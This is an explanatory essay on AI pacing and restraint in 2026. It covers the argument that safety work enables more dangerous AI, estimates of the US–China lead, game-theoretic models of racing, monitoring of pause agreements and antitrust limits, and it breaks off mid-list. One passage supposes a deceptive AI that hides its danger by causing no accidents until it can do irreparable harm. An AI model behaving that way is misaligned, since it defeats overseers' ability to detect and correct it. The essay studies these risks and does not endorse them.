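Safety work may also let developers build something more dangerous than they would otherwise have dared to. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2025) make this argument in *AI safety* by imagining a rock climber who is certain to fall. She is four feet up and wants chalk for her hands. The chalk would help her climb higher but would not prevent the fall, so if she gets it, she could die instead of breaking a few bones. AI safety work has the same effect if four premises are true.

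1. A safety failure will certainly happen. (By one of their definitions, a failure is an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.)
2. The more powerful we expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse we should expect the result to be.
3. We should expect AI to be more powerful at its first failure if we do safety work than if we don't.
4. We should not do something that we expect to make things worse.

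The argument implies that we should not do the safety work. Anyone who finds this absurd would need to identify a false premise. The argument does not apply to sterilising surgical instruments, because clean instruments don't become more dangerous over time.

Two cases from 2026 give the third premise some support, because in each, better safety work would have removed a reason for holding back. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because it was not safe enough. With a better way to keep models within their instructions, OpenAI would probably have released a more capable model in October. In June, Anthropic was waiting to give the public Mythos-level capabilities until it had safeguards that, to its knowledge, no developer had yet built.

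The argument applies differently to pausing. Safety methods, like the climber's chalk, let a developer go further, whereas a pause keeps it where it is. Pausing is open to the same objection only if the developer uses the time to work on methods that let it go further afterwards. OpenAI and Anthropic both used their pauses at least partly this way, to improve security and monitoring for the models they planned to train next.

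The strength of the argument depends heavily on how certain failure is. Suppose that AI without a certain safety method would fail at power level 10 and do 10 units of damage, while AI with the method would fail at level 20 and do 20 units. If failure is certain, the method doubles the damage. If the method also creates a chance *q* that AI never fails, the expected damage is 20(1 − *q*), so the method is worth having when *q* is above one half. If damage grows faster with power, *q* has to be closer to one. For example, if damage rises with the square of power, the two damages become 100 and 400, and *q* has to be above three quarters.

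### Replies to the argument

An optimist can reject the first premise by claiming that safety will improve faster than the danger grows. Making accidents rarer is not enough, because it postpones the first one and so makes it larger. Cappelen and colleagues give three reasons to doubt the optimist. Safety measures depend on fallible people and devices. Damage can happen without the very precise control that near-perfect safety requires. And if AI helps with safety, so that safety and danger grow at the same rate, danger will sometimes get ahead by chance, and the later this happens, the worse the results.

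Those are reasons to expect some failure eventually, but a threshold of 10,000 deaths is far lower than the end of humanity. *AI Survival Stories*, by Simon Goldstein with Cappelen and Hawthorne, who co-wrote the paper, describes several ways humanity might survive powerful AI. In *Defending Alignment*, Svarc replies that AI systems whose goals conflict with ours need not destroy us, just as states with conflicting goals often don't destroy one another. In *Estimating the Probability of AI Existential Catastrophe*, Dung argues that the list of ways to survive may be incomplete, since many powerful systems might coexist. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne respond that such coexistence is a further possibility, but that states deter one another because their powers are comparable, and people might not be able to deter a far more powerful AI. Neither critic shows that a failure is avoidable.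 If they are right, though, a late failure is less likely to destroy everything, and a lower chance of success would be enough to justify safety work.

The second premise looks doubtful when safety work limits the damage from failures as well as preventing them. Cappelen and colleagues object that such measures depend on the same fallible people, and that undoing harm is harder than causing it. But they concede that fixing handles to the rock might be a good idea. Handles would help the climber go higher, but they would also give her something to grab if she fell. The software repairs in Project Glasswing similarly make it safer to release a stronger model, while also reducing what an attacker, human or AI, can do with a model of any given strength.

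Others accept that safety work makes the first failure worse but deny that this is enough to show we shouldn't do it. Suppose a terrorist plans to blow up a village, then a town, then a city, and we can save only the village. Saving it makes the first successful attack larger, yet we should obviously save it. The paper answers that AI which seems safe may attract more investment and so bring the final disaster sooner. This is possible, but showing it would take evidence about investment, which the climbing example doesn't provide.

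People may also learn from one failure how to prevent the next. The paper replies that if chalk is a mistake on one climb, it is a mistake on every climb. This assumes that the climbs are alike, but someone who expects to learn from the first fall denies that they are.

### Accidents as warnings

*AI Survival Stories*, by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, makes a related political argument. Governments are unlikely to ban dangerous AI research until they have seen the harm it can do, so safety work that prevents a serious accident may also prevent the ban that would have followed. The paper recommends preparing to use accidents to win support for a ban.

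Sterri and Skjelbred doubt that it is permissible to make serious harm more likely for the sake of a ban that might never come. They also doubt that the plan would work. Companies could describe a small accident as a fixable technical fault, and a very large one might come too late. A deceptive AI might cause no accidents at all until it was strong enough to do irreparable damage. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne reply that they want more effort put into using accidents to change policy after they happen, and that they do not propose causing accidents or allowing them in the morally relevant sense.

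The accidents of 2026 suggest that a warning can work without mass casualties. The attack on Hugging Face hurt nobody, yet it helped prompt both OpenAI's August pause and Amodei's first essay. Other developers and the public could react only because they knew about the attack. A company that publishes its safety methods can make its rivals' systems safer and help prevent the next accident, but if it hides its own accidents, it withholds evidence that might persuade others to hold back.

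## When does restraint by a group of developers change the outcome?

Whether a real group of developers can change the outcome depends on which developers stay outside it, how far behind they are, and whether they would keep up their pace once the members slowed down.

### Three possible groups

The smallest plausible group is Anthropic and OpenAI, which together could delay the next capability until Google reached it, probably weeks or a few months later. In late November, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported that Claude Fable 5.2 led another index, from Artificial Analysis, with 65 points. The best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47, and models from OpenAI, Google and Meta scored in between. Google would also lose little if it could no longer learn from the two leaders. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026),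 Google and OpenAI developed many of the field's main innovations themselves.

If Google, Meta and SpaceX joined, the closest competitors outside the group would be Chinese. They are further behind, have far less computing power and learn a lot from American models. Japanese developers may matter too. American officials told Axios, for *Behind the Curtain* (2026), that both Japanese and Chinese models had come closer to the frontier than intelligence agencies expected.

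A group of all the American and Chinese developers would leave out Japanese companies and European ones such as Mistral. Based on figures in Epoch AI's newsletter, about 82% of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States and China since 2022, so developers outside the group would have much less to work with. They could still rent some from Asian data centres, which have spare capacity now that new American rules restrict their Chinese customers, according to a Bloomberg report cited by Tom's Hardware.

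| Group | Nearest outsiders | How far behind they are | How much they rely on the group's work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and OpenAI | Google, then Meta | Probably weeks to a few months | Little |
| All American frontier developers | Chinese developers | About six to seven months | A good deal |
| American and Chinese developers | Japanese and European developers | Uncertain | Probably a good deal |

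Most of the argument is about the second group, because American companies and their government could act without China's consent. Whether that would achieve anything depends on how much Chinese developers would slow down too.

### How followers learn from leaders

The best-known way to learn from a rival's model is distillation, which Toner (2026) defined for the US Senate as prompting one model to generate outputs that can be used to train another. It saves the follower much expensive trial and error. Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* reports that American companies now spend more than half of their computing resources on techniques related to reinforcement learning. A follower can train on the answers these techniques produce. In one study, training a small model on 800,000 examples from DeepSeek's most powerful model raised its score on a mathematics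 test from 14.6% to 45.8%. Anthropic said in September that five Chinese firms had collected more than 180 million messages from its models in five months.

Followers have other ways to save effort. They can buy training data and practice environments cheaply a few months after the leaders paid full price, copy methods the leaders have already proved, hire people who know those methods, or steal secrets. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, calls all of this "drafting", after the cyclist who rides behind another to escape the wind.

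The Hindustan Times article compares China to a water-skier, who can briefly go faster than the boat but can't overtake it by holding on to the rope. If the American companies stopped, Chinese developers could still learn from the models already on sale, so at first they might keep catching up almost as fast as before. They would slow down once they drew level and had nothing more advanced to copy.

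### ChinaTalk's study of an American slowdown

In December 2026 ChinaTalk published an estimate of what would happen to Chinese AI if the United States slowed its own. It combines earlier work by Epoch AI and the Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington.

1. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by about seven months on average, going by release dates.
2. The Institute for Progress estimates that the top American companies have about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese ones, even counting what the Chinese rent abroad. Judging by how capabilities have grown with computing power in the past, that should give the Americans a lead of about 13 months.
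3. The institute estimates that distillation wins back about 6.5 of those months, which leaves a gap close to the one Epoch AI observes.

ChinaTalk concludes that Chinese developers are about six to seven months behind and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't follow American work. It then considers two kinds of slowdown.

The first limits what American companies put into development, for example by capping their computing power or their use of AI to automate AI research. ChinaTalk expects this to reduce their lead substantially but probably not eliminate it, because each further step in capability takes a multiple of the computing power that the last one did. By a rough calculation from the institute's figures, if a sixteenfold advantage in computing power gives American companies a 13-month lead, each of its four doublings gives them a little over three months. Giving up half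 their computing power would then shorten their lead by about three months and leave them with eight times as much computing power as their Chinese rivals.

In the second scenario, companies keep training at full speed but test new models for longer before releasing them. ChinaTalk finds that this would probably preserve the true gap and might widen it, because Chinese developers would have only older models to learn from. It estimates that American companies already hold their best models back long enough to add two months to the seven-month gap between released models, which makes the true gap about nine months. If American companies waited another six months and Chinese developers somehow kept to their old schedule, the gap between released models would shrink to one month, but the true gap would still be nine because American companies would have kept training. If the wait slowed Chinese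 developers at all, the true gap would grow.

American companies would lose income by delaying release, though ChinaTalk doubts that all of that income would go to Chinese competitors. It says that delayed release "isn't pacing", because capabilities keep growing, but suggests that the United States could combine it with limits on inputs.

Overall, it concludes that slowing down is more compatible with keeping the lead than many people think, so the United States may not need an agreement with China before it regulates. That contradicts a common view in Washington. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* quotes David Sacks, the former Trump official, as saying that America was only six to nine months ahead and that "every month counts".

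### How reliable the month figures are

Other estimates of the observed gap run from about four months to eight. NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* reports that the UK's AI Security Institute puts leading Chinese open-weight models four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten for most of 2025. Mozilla, the nonprofit behind Firefox, estimated 4.4 months for open models in September, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind. Mozilla campaigns for open models, and The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* suggests the US agency may also have a political agenda, so each has some reason to prefer its own estimate.

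*US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (The Business Times, 2026) cites a Bloomberg Intelligence report that found a much smaller gap of 3%. The report compares scores on a single benchmark, where DeepSeek had 81.1 and Anthropic 83.4. We can't convert that gap into months without knowing how long it takes to gain two points.

All of these figures describe the past. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 explains that a gap usually means how long ago the leader was where the follower is now. A group planning a pause needs to know its lead, which is how long the follower will take to reach the leader's present level. The two are equal only if the follower makes that progress as fast as the leader did. A Chinese company might take longer if it has fewer chips, or less time if it can copy the finished model.

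ChinaTalk's numbers are also not quite consistent. If the true gap is nine months and Chinese developers would be 13 months behind without following, then following saves them four months, not the 6.5 or more that ChinaTalk assumes. If it does save 6.5 months, they would be more than 15 months behind without it. The conversion from computing power to time is uncertain too. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* equates a tenfold advantage with one to two years, so a sixteenfold advantage would be worth 14 to 29 months. A longer lead would strengthen ChinaTalk's conclusion, but with a range this wide, the 13-month figure is weak evidence.

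The estimate of how much distillation helps has some support. Epoch AI tentatively guesses that a developer can use distillation to get close to the frontier with several times less computing power. If "several" means four, that is two doublings, or 6.5 months at the institute's rate. But this isn't independent confirmation, because both estimates draw on the same DeepSeek experiments. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert is more doubtful, and in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* he calls the likely impact of the campaigns that Anthropic had disclosed "very mixed". Moonshot attributes the improvements in its Kimi K3 model to a new architecture and denies that they came from distillation.

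ByteDance offers the closest thing to a real test. In July its founder, Zhang Yiming, told staff that the company would not use distillation to improve its models and acknowledged that this was causing it to fall behind. He had no obvious reason to invent that. Still, this is one company's account, it does not say how many months behind the company fell, and other difficulties may have contributed.

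The whole Chinese industry is now in a similar position. Anthropic says its new defences have cut the data that distillers collect by 90–99%, though it expects them to find ways around the defences. If following really accounts for half of the American lead, the gap should widen during 2027. That effect will be harder to measure because the United States also restricted Chinese companies' access to overseas data centres from 19 November. In VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution suggests a way to tell the two causes apart. He expects the loss of distillation to slow updates to existing models first, and the loss of computing power to delay mainly the large training runs behind flagship models.

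### When outsiders would not slow down

**Independent research.** A follower that makes its own discoveries doesn't need the leader to go first. Epoch AI considers three ways a developer with less computing power could gain on the leader, and thinks only this one could put it ahead. The other two, copying methods and distilling models, mainly help it catch up. DeepSeek has produced important techniques for using chips more efficiently. But Epoch AI sees no reason for developers with fewer chips to innovate faster, since they can run fewer experiments. It adds that richer companies can copy the ideas they publish.

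Cutting a follower off may push it towards independence. Zhang told his staff that distillation would let ByteDance keep closing the gap with the leaders but would make it "difficult to truly surpass" them. AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* reports that DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, similarly said in 2024 that China would always be a follower unless it became more original. If other Chinese companies copy ByteDance, an American slowdown in a few years would affect them less than one now.

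A follower with enough computing power could overtake a leader that had stopped. China doesn't have that much yet. Mint's *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard* reports an Institute for Progress estimate that nearly a quarter of China's AI computing power comes from remote access and another fifth from smuggled chips. At the rate used above, losing both would set Chinese developers back about three more months. A person familiar with Moonshot told Reuters that the gap between its major releases could grow from six months to more than a year if it lost all its overseas computing power.

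The same restrictions give China a stronger reason to make its own chips. Alibaba is training its next Qwen models on chips it designed itself, according to The Korea Times' *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs* (2026). Paul Triolo, a consultant, told VOA that 2027 would be critical in showing whether Chinese hardware can sustain long training runs. In April 2026, Epoch AI thought the gap was unlikely to narrow much within two or three years, but it was far less sure about later years.

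People who fear a Chinese lead also point to the country's engineers, electricity and data. Qian argues in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that these advantages help China little during a slowdown. Electricity can't replace missing chips, and Chinese text makes up only about 1.1% of the web. Of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 still did in 2025.

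Outsiders could steal a model that its developer has withheld from release by copying its weights. If a group pauses training instead, there is no newer model to steal, but stolen research plans could still help an outsider go beyond the level at which the group stopped. Companies that slow down without securing their systems may therefore lose more of their lead than ChinaTalk's figures imply.

### Delaying what a group cannot prevent

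Suppose American companies would reach a dangerous capability in month 12 and Chinese companies in month 19, but all the American companies stop for good. If the Chinese companies keep to their schedule, the capability arrives seven months later than it would have. If having no one to follow slows them to the 13-month lag that their own computing power would give them, it arrives 13 months later. The real delay would probably be somewhere in between, because Chinese developers would keep what they had already learned, but in either case the American companies would only delay the capability, not prevent it.

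A shorter pause can have a different result. If the American companies stop for ten months and then resume, they arrive in month 22. A Chinese company that had kept to its schedule would have arrived three months earlier. But if the Chinese company had fallen back to month 25, the American companies would have gained the full ten months and still arrived first.

The same limit applies if the leaders slow to half speed. With a seven-month lead, a follower that kept its old pace would catch them after 14 months, and they would have delayed themselves by seven months.

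A delay lowers the danger only if someone uses the time well. Amodei, quoted in TechRadar's *Pacing The Frontier*, believed developers could greatly reduce the risk if slowing down gained "an extra year or two" and they used it to advance alignment, the work of making AI act as its makers intend. On ChinaTalk's figures, the American companies might manage a one-year delay by themselves if Chinese developers depend on them heavily. A two-year delay would almost certainly require China to slow down as well, or a much larger American lead.

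At the steady rate of progress in Gan's model, seven months of safety research would cut the later danger to about 55% of what it would have been, and 13 months to about 33%. These percentages assume that whoever builds the system uses the research. If the American companies stopped and a Chinese company built the system first, the American companies' safety work would help only if they had shared it and the Chinese company had adopted it.

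A group's lead delays nothing if the group never uses it to slow down and only tries to get further ahead. Amodei wants American companies to keep the lead as large as possible so that they have room to slow down. When Qian asked people in Washington how far ahead would be far enough, nobody had a clear answer.

### How China answered the American calls

Beijing rejected the calls of September 2026. The Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that "fearmongering, confrontation and malicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance, according to TechRadar. Commentators in the *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, were blunter. The Russian state outlet Sputnik relayed their remarks in *US AI Slow Down Tug-Of-War Designed to Contain China* (2026). The telecoms analyst Ma Jihua predicted that no company would really slow down, because each wanted the others to stop while it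 kept going. Li Yong, of the China Association of International Trade, called the safety argument a packaged story that protected the companies' interests.

These reactions are weaker evidence than they seem of how China would respond to an actual slowdown. In his essay, Amodei had also called a Chinese lead a grave danger to the world and asked Washington for stricter chip controls and a crackdown on distillation. Chinese officials were responding to all of this together. They had not rejected a slowdown on equal terms, because nobody had offered them one.

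China's leaders take some of the dangers seriously. The day after Amodei's essay, the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, published an article warning that AI could threaten China through cyberattacks, data leaks and political rumours. Associated Press' *As the World Debates the Risks of AI* (2026) reports that the article named Claude and GPT as tools that could make security flaws easier to find and exploit. Chen's main concern was hostile people using AI against the state. That concern might lead Beijing to restrict the release of a powerful hacking model, but it gives Beijing less reason to stop training one.

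Chinese companies have delayed releases before. In ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment recalls that in 2023 they held models back for three to six months while regulators wrote rules for generative AI and worked through the first approvals. Those rules were mostly about political content, but Sheehan thinks the same regulatory process could deal with cyberattacks. It may be needed soon, since a co-founder of Zhipu predicted a Chinese equivalent of Mythos by the end of 2026, and the American think tank IAPS expects one in February 2027.

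Chinese companies have talked mostly about catching up. In June Elon Musk predicted that a Chinese company would match Anthropic's Fable model in early 2027, and Tang Jie, who runs Zhipu, replied that it "won't take that long". By late November Zhipu's next flagship, GLM-5.5, was behind schedule, and a source told Reuters that the new American restrictions could delay it until 2027. Tencent's president said training would slow down there too. Both companies were short of computing power, so their delays don't show whether Chinese developers would hold back by choice if the Americans did.

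## What makes joint restraint hold or break down?

Even a group large enough to change the outcome can do so only if its members keep to the plan, and in a prisoner's dilemma each member gains by breaking it. That incentive can disappear if the danger is greater or the prize is smaller, if a rival would soon notice and race too, or if a government would punish any member that broke the plan. Three models from 2026 concern how far these remedies work.

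### Two firms that watch each other

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh model two firms that choose at every moment how fast to develop AI, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (racing). Safety knowledge advances by itself at a fixed speed *g* between 0 and 1. The firms risk a disaster that permanently ends both their profits only when the more capable firm is beyond what safety knowledge can handle. A firm's profit grows at rate *α* with its own capability and shrinks at a smaller rate *β* with its rival's.

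In the racing equilibrium, both firms always go at full speed. In the pacing equilibrium, firms that are level move exactly as fast as safety does, and a firm that is slightly ahead waits for the other to catch up. If both have gone a little beyond the safe level, they pause until safety reaches them. If they have gone far beyond it, it is too late to start pacing, and they race on because the lost growth and continued danger during the wait would be too great.

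Suppose the risk is a constant rate *λ* whenever AI is beyond the safe level. If both firms race instead of pacing, their profits grow faster by (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), so both prefer pacing when *λ* is at least that large. A leader whose rival will race regardless faces a harder choice. It can escape the danger for a while by slowing to the speed of safety, but this reduces its profit growth by (1 − *g*)*α* because its rival doesn't slow down with it.

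With *α* = 2, *β* = 1 and *g* = ½, these two thresholds are 0.5 and 1.

- Below 0.5, the firms race, and permanent pacing is impossible.
- Between 0.5 and 1, both racing and pacing are equilibria.
- Above 1, pacing is an equilibrium and permanent racing is not.

In the lowest range, each firm earns more when both race than when both pace, even after allowing for its own chance of ruin. The firms are therefore not in a prisoner's dilemma, and inspections and promises would not help. The public might still want them to slow down, but the firms in the model count only their own losses.

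In the middle range the firms are in a stag hunt, and a leader loses by holding back if its rival never does the same. In one of the paper's examples, a leader that slows until its rival catches up and then races earns 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit, compared with 0.3448 if it races immediately. Even this loss of about 1.5% is enough to make the leader race.

### Why faster safety work may not end the race

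If the risk is constant, permanent racing is no longer an equilibrium when safety progress is fast enough. As *g* approaches 1, the upper threshold falls towards zero. With *λ* at 0.9, permanent racing stops being an equilibrium once *g* exceeds 0.55.

The result changes if the risk rises steadily with the distance beyond the safe level. As the speed of safety progress approaches the firms' maximum speed, racing firms move beyond the safe level more slowly, so their gain from racing and the danger they face shrink together. With the same *α* and *β* and a discount rate of 3, racing persists at every safety speed below the maximum if the risk rises by no more than 4 for each unit of distance. Faster safety progress never makes pacing harder to sustain in the model, but a firm that expects its rival to race may still race.

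The analysis so far assumes that each firm can immediately see what the other is doing. Fudenberg and Koh also consider firms that can hide new models for a fixed time before releasing them. A cheater can then race unobserved and keep the lead it builds, even if its rival starts racing as soon as it finds out. In the middle range, pacing holds only if the delay is short enough. With the numbers above and constant risk, the longest delay at which pacing holds is about three times as long when *λ* is 0.9 as when *λ* is 0.7. Above the upper threshold, pacing holds whatever the delay, because outrunning safety would harm the cheater. Evaluators inside both companies would help in the middle range by revealing progress before release.

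### Two states that choose only once

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a preprint by Edward Roussel of KU Leuven and six colleagues, concerns two states deciding whether to race towards superintelligence or pause. Racing makes a state more likely to win but carries a 15% risk of disaster if it does. The outcome depends on four other quantities:

- the gap in capability between the frontrunner and the laggard;
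- the winner's advantage, *W*, from 0 if losing safely is as good as winning to 1 if the winner takes everything;
- the cost of losing control of the AI, *C*, where 1 is the value of a safe win;
- technological uncertainty, *σ*, which makes the result depend more on luck and less on capability.

The paper's formulas give the following ranges of *C* when *W* is 1 and *σ* is 0.1. The first column is the frontrunner's chance of winning if both states make the same choice.

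| Frontrunner's chance | Both race ("Preemption") | Only the laggard races ("Subversion") | Both race or both pause ("Trust") | Both pause ("Safe Harmony") |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Below 1.6 | Never | 1.6 to 8.9 | Above 8.9 |
| 70% | Below 2.6 | Never | 2.6 to 4.9 | Above 4.9 |
| 90% | Below 1.0 | 1.0 to 3.7 | Never | Above 3.7 |

Two evenly matched states will race if they think disaster would be less than 1.6 times as bad as a safe win would be good. If they think it would be between 1.6 and 8.9 times as bad, each will pause if it trusts the other to pause. A state that is far ahead may pause even if it expects its rival to race, because it is likely to win anyway and wants to win safely. That gives the state that is behind a chance to overtake by being reckless.

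A smaller prize makes restraint easier. Reducing the prize, *W*, to 0.7 lowers the thresholds for equal states from 1.6 and 8.9 to 0.8 and 5.9. Doubling *σ* instead lowers them to 0.8 and 2.2, because a state gains less from a sprint if luck largely decides the result.

If both states pause under this model's "moratorium", one of them still wins, but safely. The model therefore doesn't show that either would accept a permanent ban. Each state also makes only one decision, so neither can restart after discovering that the other has cheated.

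Roussel and colleagues argue that governments increasingly see losing control of AI as damaging, which would move the world towards the cooperative ranges. Most of their evidence dates from 2023 and 2024: open letters, opinion polls, the Bletchley summit and new AI safety institutes. This evidence shows growing concern but doesn't establish that *C* has passed any particular threshold in Washington or Beijing. In September 2026 President Trump called the claim that AI will take over and destroy the world a "hoax", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026).

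### An agreement that runs out of time

A country that agrees to pause keeps its computers and can buy more. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) examines a 36-month pause between two countries, one six months behind the other. If the follower began secret research at the start of the pause, it could overtake a stationary leader in 12 months. That is twice its original lag because most of its progress comes from learning from the leader, which helps less as the gap closes. Computing power doubles every six months during the pause, so secret research goes faster if it starts later. The follower would need 8.6 months to catch up if it started after one year of compliance, and 5.7 months if it started after two.

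In Gan's model, two countries can pay for monitoring that has a steady chance of exposing a secret programme. In the payoffs Gan chose for illustration, each country gets 2.5 if both comply, 1 if both race, and 3.2 if it breaks the agreement and the other doesn't respond in time.

1. If the other country discovers the breakout in time, it restarts its own research and the cheater gets 1 instead of 3.2. Cheating stops being worthwhile when the chance of timely discovery reaches 0.7/2.2, or about 32%.
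2. Each country gains 1.5 from cooperating, so it won't pay more than that for monitoring. At the assumed price, this buys an average of 0.056 discoveries a month.
3. At that rate, the chance of discovery takes 6.9 months to reach 32%.
4. The follower's catch-up time falls to 6.9 months in month 18.9. After that, enough monitoring to deter cheating would cost more than the agreement is worth.

| Assumption changed | Last month in which cooperation is possible |
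|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never possible |
| Restarting research takes two months | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Both countries commit to the same safety research, and inspectors verify it | 25.5 |
| The follower, still six months behind, has as much computing power as the leader and does all its own research | Never possible |

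The figure of 31.8 months is where the game stops applying, because the scheduled restart would then come before a cheater could catch up.

Gan chose the payoffs and the price of monitoring rather than estimating them, so the months in his results are not forecasts. The results also depend on how dangerous he assumes racing to be. With the risks from the race scenario behind the model, where racing leads to catastrophe 80% of the time, cooperation is possible only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. In a milder scenario, where that risk is 28%, it is possible only for the first few days at the original price of monitoring. A more secure conclusion is that a fixed lead gives less and less time to respond if computing power keeps growing.

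The minimum level of monitoring needed to deter a country from cheating would still let 68% of breakouts succeed. Gan also assumes that overtaking the leader is decisive. In his simulation, a follower that cheats from the start overtakes the leader, but a leader that resumes on schedule still reaches the final level of capability first, in month 39.6.

A joint pause is better than a pause by the leading country alone mainly because it can last longer. If the leader alone pauses for 12 months to work on safety, the chance of catastrophe falls from 80% to 29%. If both countries do, it falls to 27%. The leader can't pause alone for more than 12 months without losing its lead, but a joint pause of 24 months lowers the chance of catastrophe to 7%. These figures assume that the danger ends when the first country finishes. If it lasts until the follower also finishes, the chance of catastrophe with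 a 24-month joint pause is still 79%.

### Where the models disagree

| | Fudenberg and Koh | Roussel and colleagues | Gan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Players | Two firms | Two states | Two states |
| Detection of cheating | Immediate, or after a fixed delay | Too late to respond | By chance, and at a cost |
| Response to cheating | The rival may race | None | The rival restarts research |
| Prize | Extra profit that grows with the lead | A single win, worth up to everything | Strategic control |

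The models differ on whether evenly matched rivals can sustain joint restraint. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can both hold back indefinitely once they are level, because a brief lead brings little extra profit. In Gan's model, equal countries can't keep an agreement if simply passing the other is decisive, because a secret programme gets ahead at once. If gaining a decisive advantage takes the equivalent of 12 months of full-speed progress, they can cooperate until month 12.4. Anthropic and OpenAI, which are close to level, are more like Fudenberg and Koh's firms if they are competing for customers, and Gan's countries if recursive self-improvement would let the winner pull away permanently.

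Fudenberg and Koh also disagree with Gan about whether greater danger helps. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, it always favours pacing. In Gan's, it can make an agreement impossible, because if a race would probably end in catastrophe, a country that discovers cheating may prefer to stay paused, and its rival can then cheat without fear of a response. The results differ because danger also deters the potential cheater in Fudenberg and Koh's model. Above their upper threshold, a firm loses more than it gains by outrunning safety, so it holds back without being threatened.

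Trust matters in all three models because racing remains an equilibrium alongside restraint. This is true in the middle range of the first model, in the Trust range of the second, and in Gan's model even after the countries have paid for monitoring. Good monitoring makes cooperation possible, but each side still has to expect the other to cooperate.

### What inspectors could check

In June, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* set out conditions for a credible pause. Several leading developers in several countries would have to stop on the same terms and be able to verify that the others had stopped. They would also have to agree on what starts the pause, what ends it and who settles disputes.

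Developers can easily see when a rival releases a model, but an agreement on releases would not limit training. To check training, inspectors would have to track chips. Gan describes a scheme from the AI Futures Project in which the United States and China declare their computing power, inspectors count chips and audit data centres, and frontier training takes place only in audited facilities. Research would also have to become transparent. The proposed pause lasts five years, from 2035 to 2040. That is much longer than the 19 months in Gan's main example, so the pause would need cheaper monitoring, faster responses or limits on new chips.

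Inspectors would find it harder to check how a company uses a model internally. For example, Anthropic's promise to keep a new model out of capabilities research for 14 days limits the tasks its staff and agents may give the model. Inspectors can't tell whether the limit is followed by counting chips, but an evaluator with access to internal records might be able to.

The access that monitoring requires can be a reason to refuse it. Coe and Vaynman's 2020 study of arms control raised the problem that the openness needed to prove compliance can make a country less secure. Similarly, worry about trade secrets has limited evaluators' access at Anthropic and OpenAI. Gan counts the money that monitoring costs but leaves out these security risks. Gan also leaves out false alarms, though a mistaken accusation could restart the race.

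### Whether American law lets rivals agree to slow down

Competition law treats agreements between rivals to produce less as one of the most serious violations. In *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, Felstead (2026) explains why this makes a joint pause legally difficult under Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against such agreements. Courts weigh the benefits of most deals between competitors against the harms, but they ordinarily condemn agreements to limit output without considering any justification. A joint pause is, in form, an agreement to limit output, because the developers agree to stop developing and releasing products.

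The risk depends on how the companies arrange the pause. Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett's *Coordinated Pausing* describes four versions of a scheme in which developers stop work when a model fails a safety test.

| Version | Legal risk, according to Felstead |
|---|---|
| Each developer decides for itself, under public pressure | Little, because there is no agreement |
| Developers formally agree to pause together | High |
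| Each developer contracts separately with the same auditor | Lower than a formal agreement, but one company's failure still limits another's output |
| The law requires developers to pause | Largely gone, because obeying a law is not a conspiracy |

A formal pact needs commitments, notifications, inspections and penalties, all of which are evidence of an agreement in an antitrust case. Even if a court weighed the pact's benefits, it might not count safety among them. When an association of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would endanger the public, the Supreme Court rejected the argument as a "frontal assault" on the policy of the Sherman Act.

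A court might treat a catastrophic danger differently, but finding out could take years. Companies that lost could owe three times the damages they caused, and state attorneys general could sue even if the federal government chose not to. Federal agencies have opened an inquiry into new guidance on cooperation between competitors. In November, *10 Ways AI Labs Can Limit Antitrust Risks Of Safety Pacts* (Seul, Kully and Serafino, 2026) still treated the risk as something for companies to manage.

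Fudenberg and Koh's pacing equilibrium requires no contract, since each firm only watches its rival and responds. By Felstead's reasoning, it should be much safer legally than a formal pact. OpenAI's public decision in September to match Anthropic's pledge on evaluators fits this pattern. But in the model, this restraint works only when pacing benefits the firms and they can see each other's progress.

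### The proposals of 2026

*Pacing the Frontier*, a statement from July signed by 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies, asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". It doesn't ask anyone to slow down yet. Amodei signed it, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wrote that he signed partly because the statement helps establish common knowledge that coordination may be necessary. Such common knowledge would help in a stag hunt, where each developer prefers to hold back if it expects the others to do the same.

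Amodei's September essay went further and proposed three steps: evaluators inside companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic could take only the first alone. Some members of Congress wanted more. The Tribune's *It doesn't go nearly far enough* (2026) reports that Ro Khanna called for a ban on self-improving AI and for criminal penalties, and that Ted Lieu asked Amodei to certify that Anthropic could switch its models off.

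In November Amodei proposed five rules for legislation, described in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) and InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026).

1. Companies would assess the risks before training an advanced model or using it internally.
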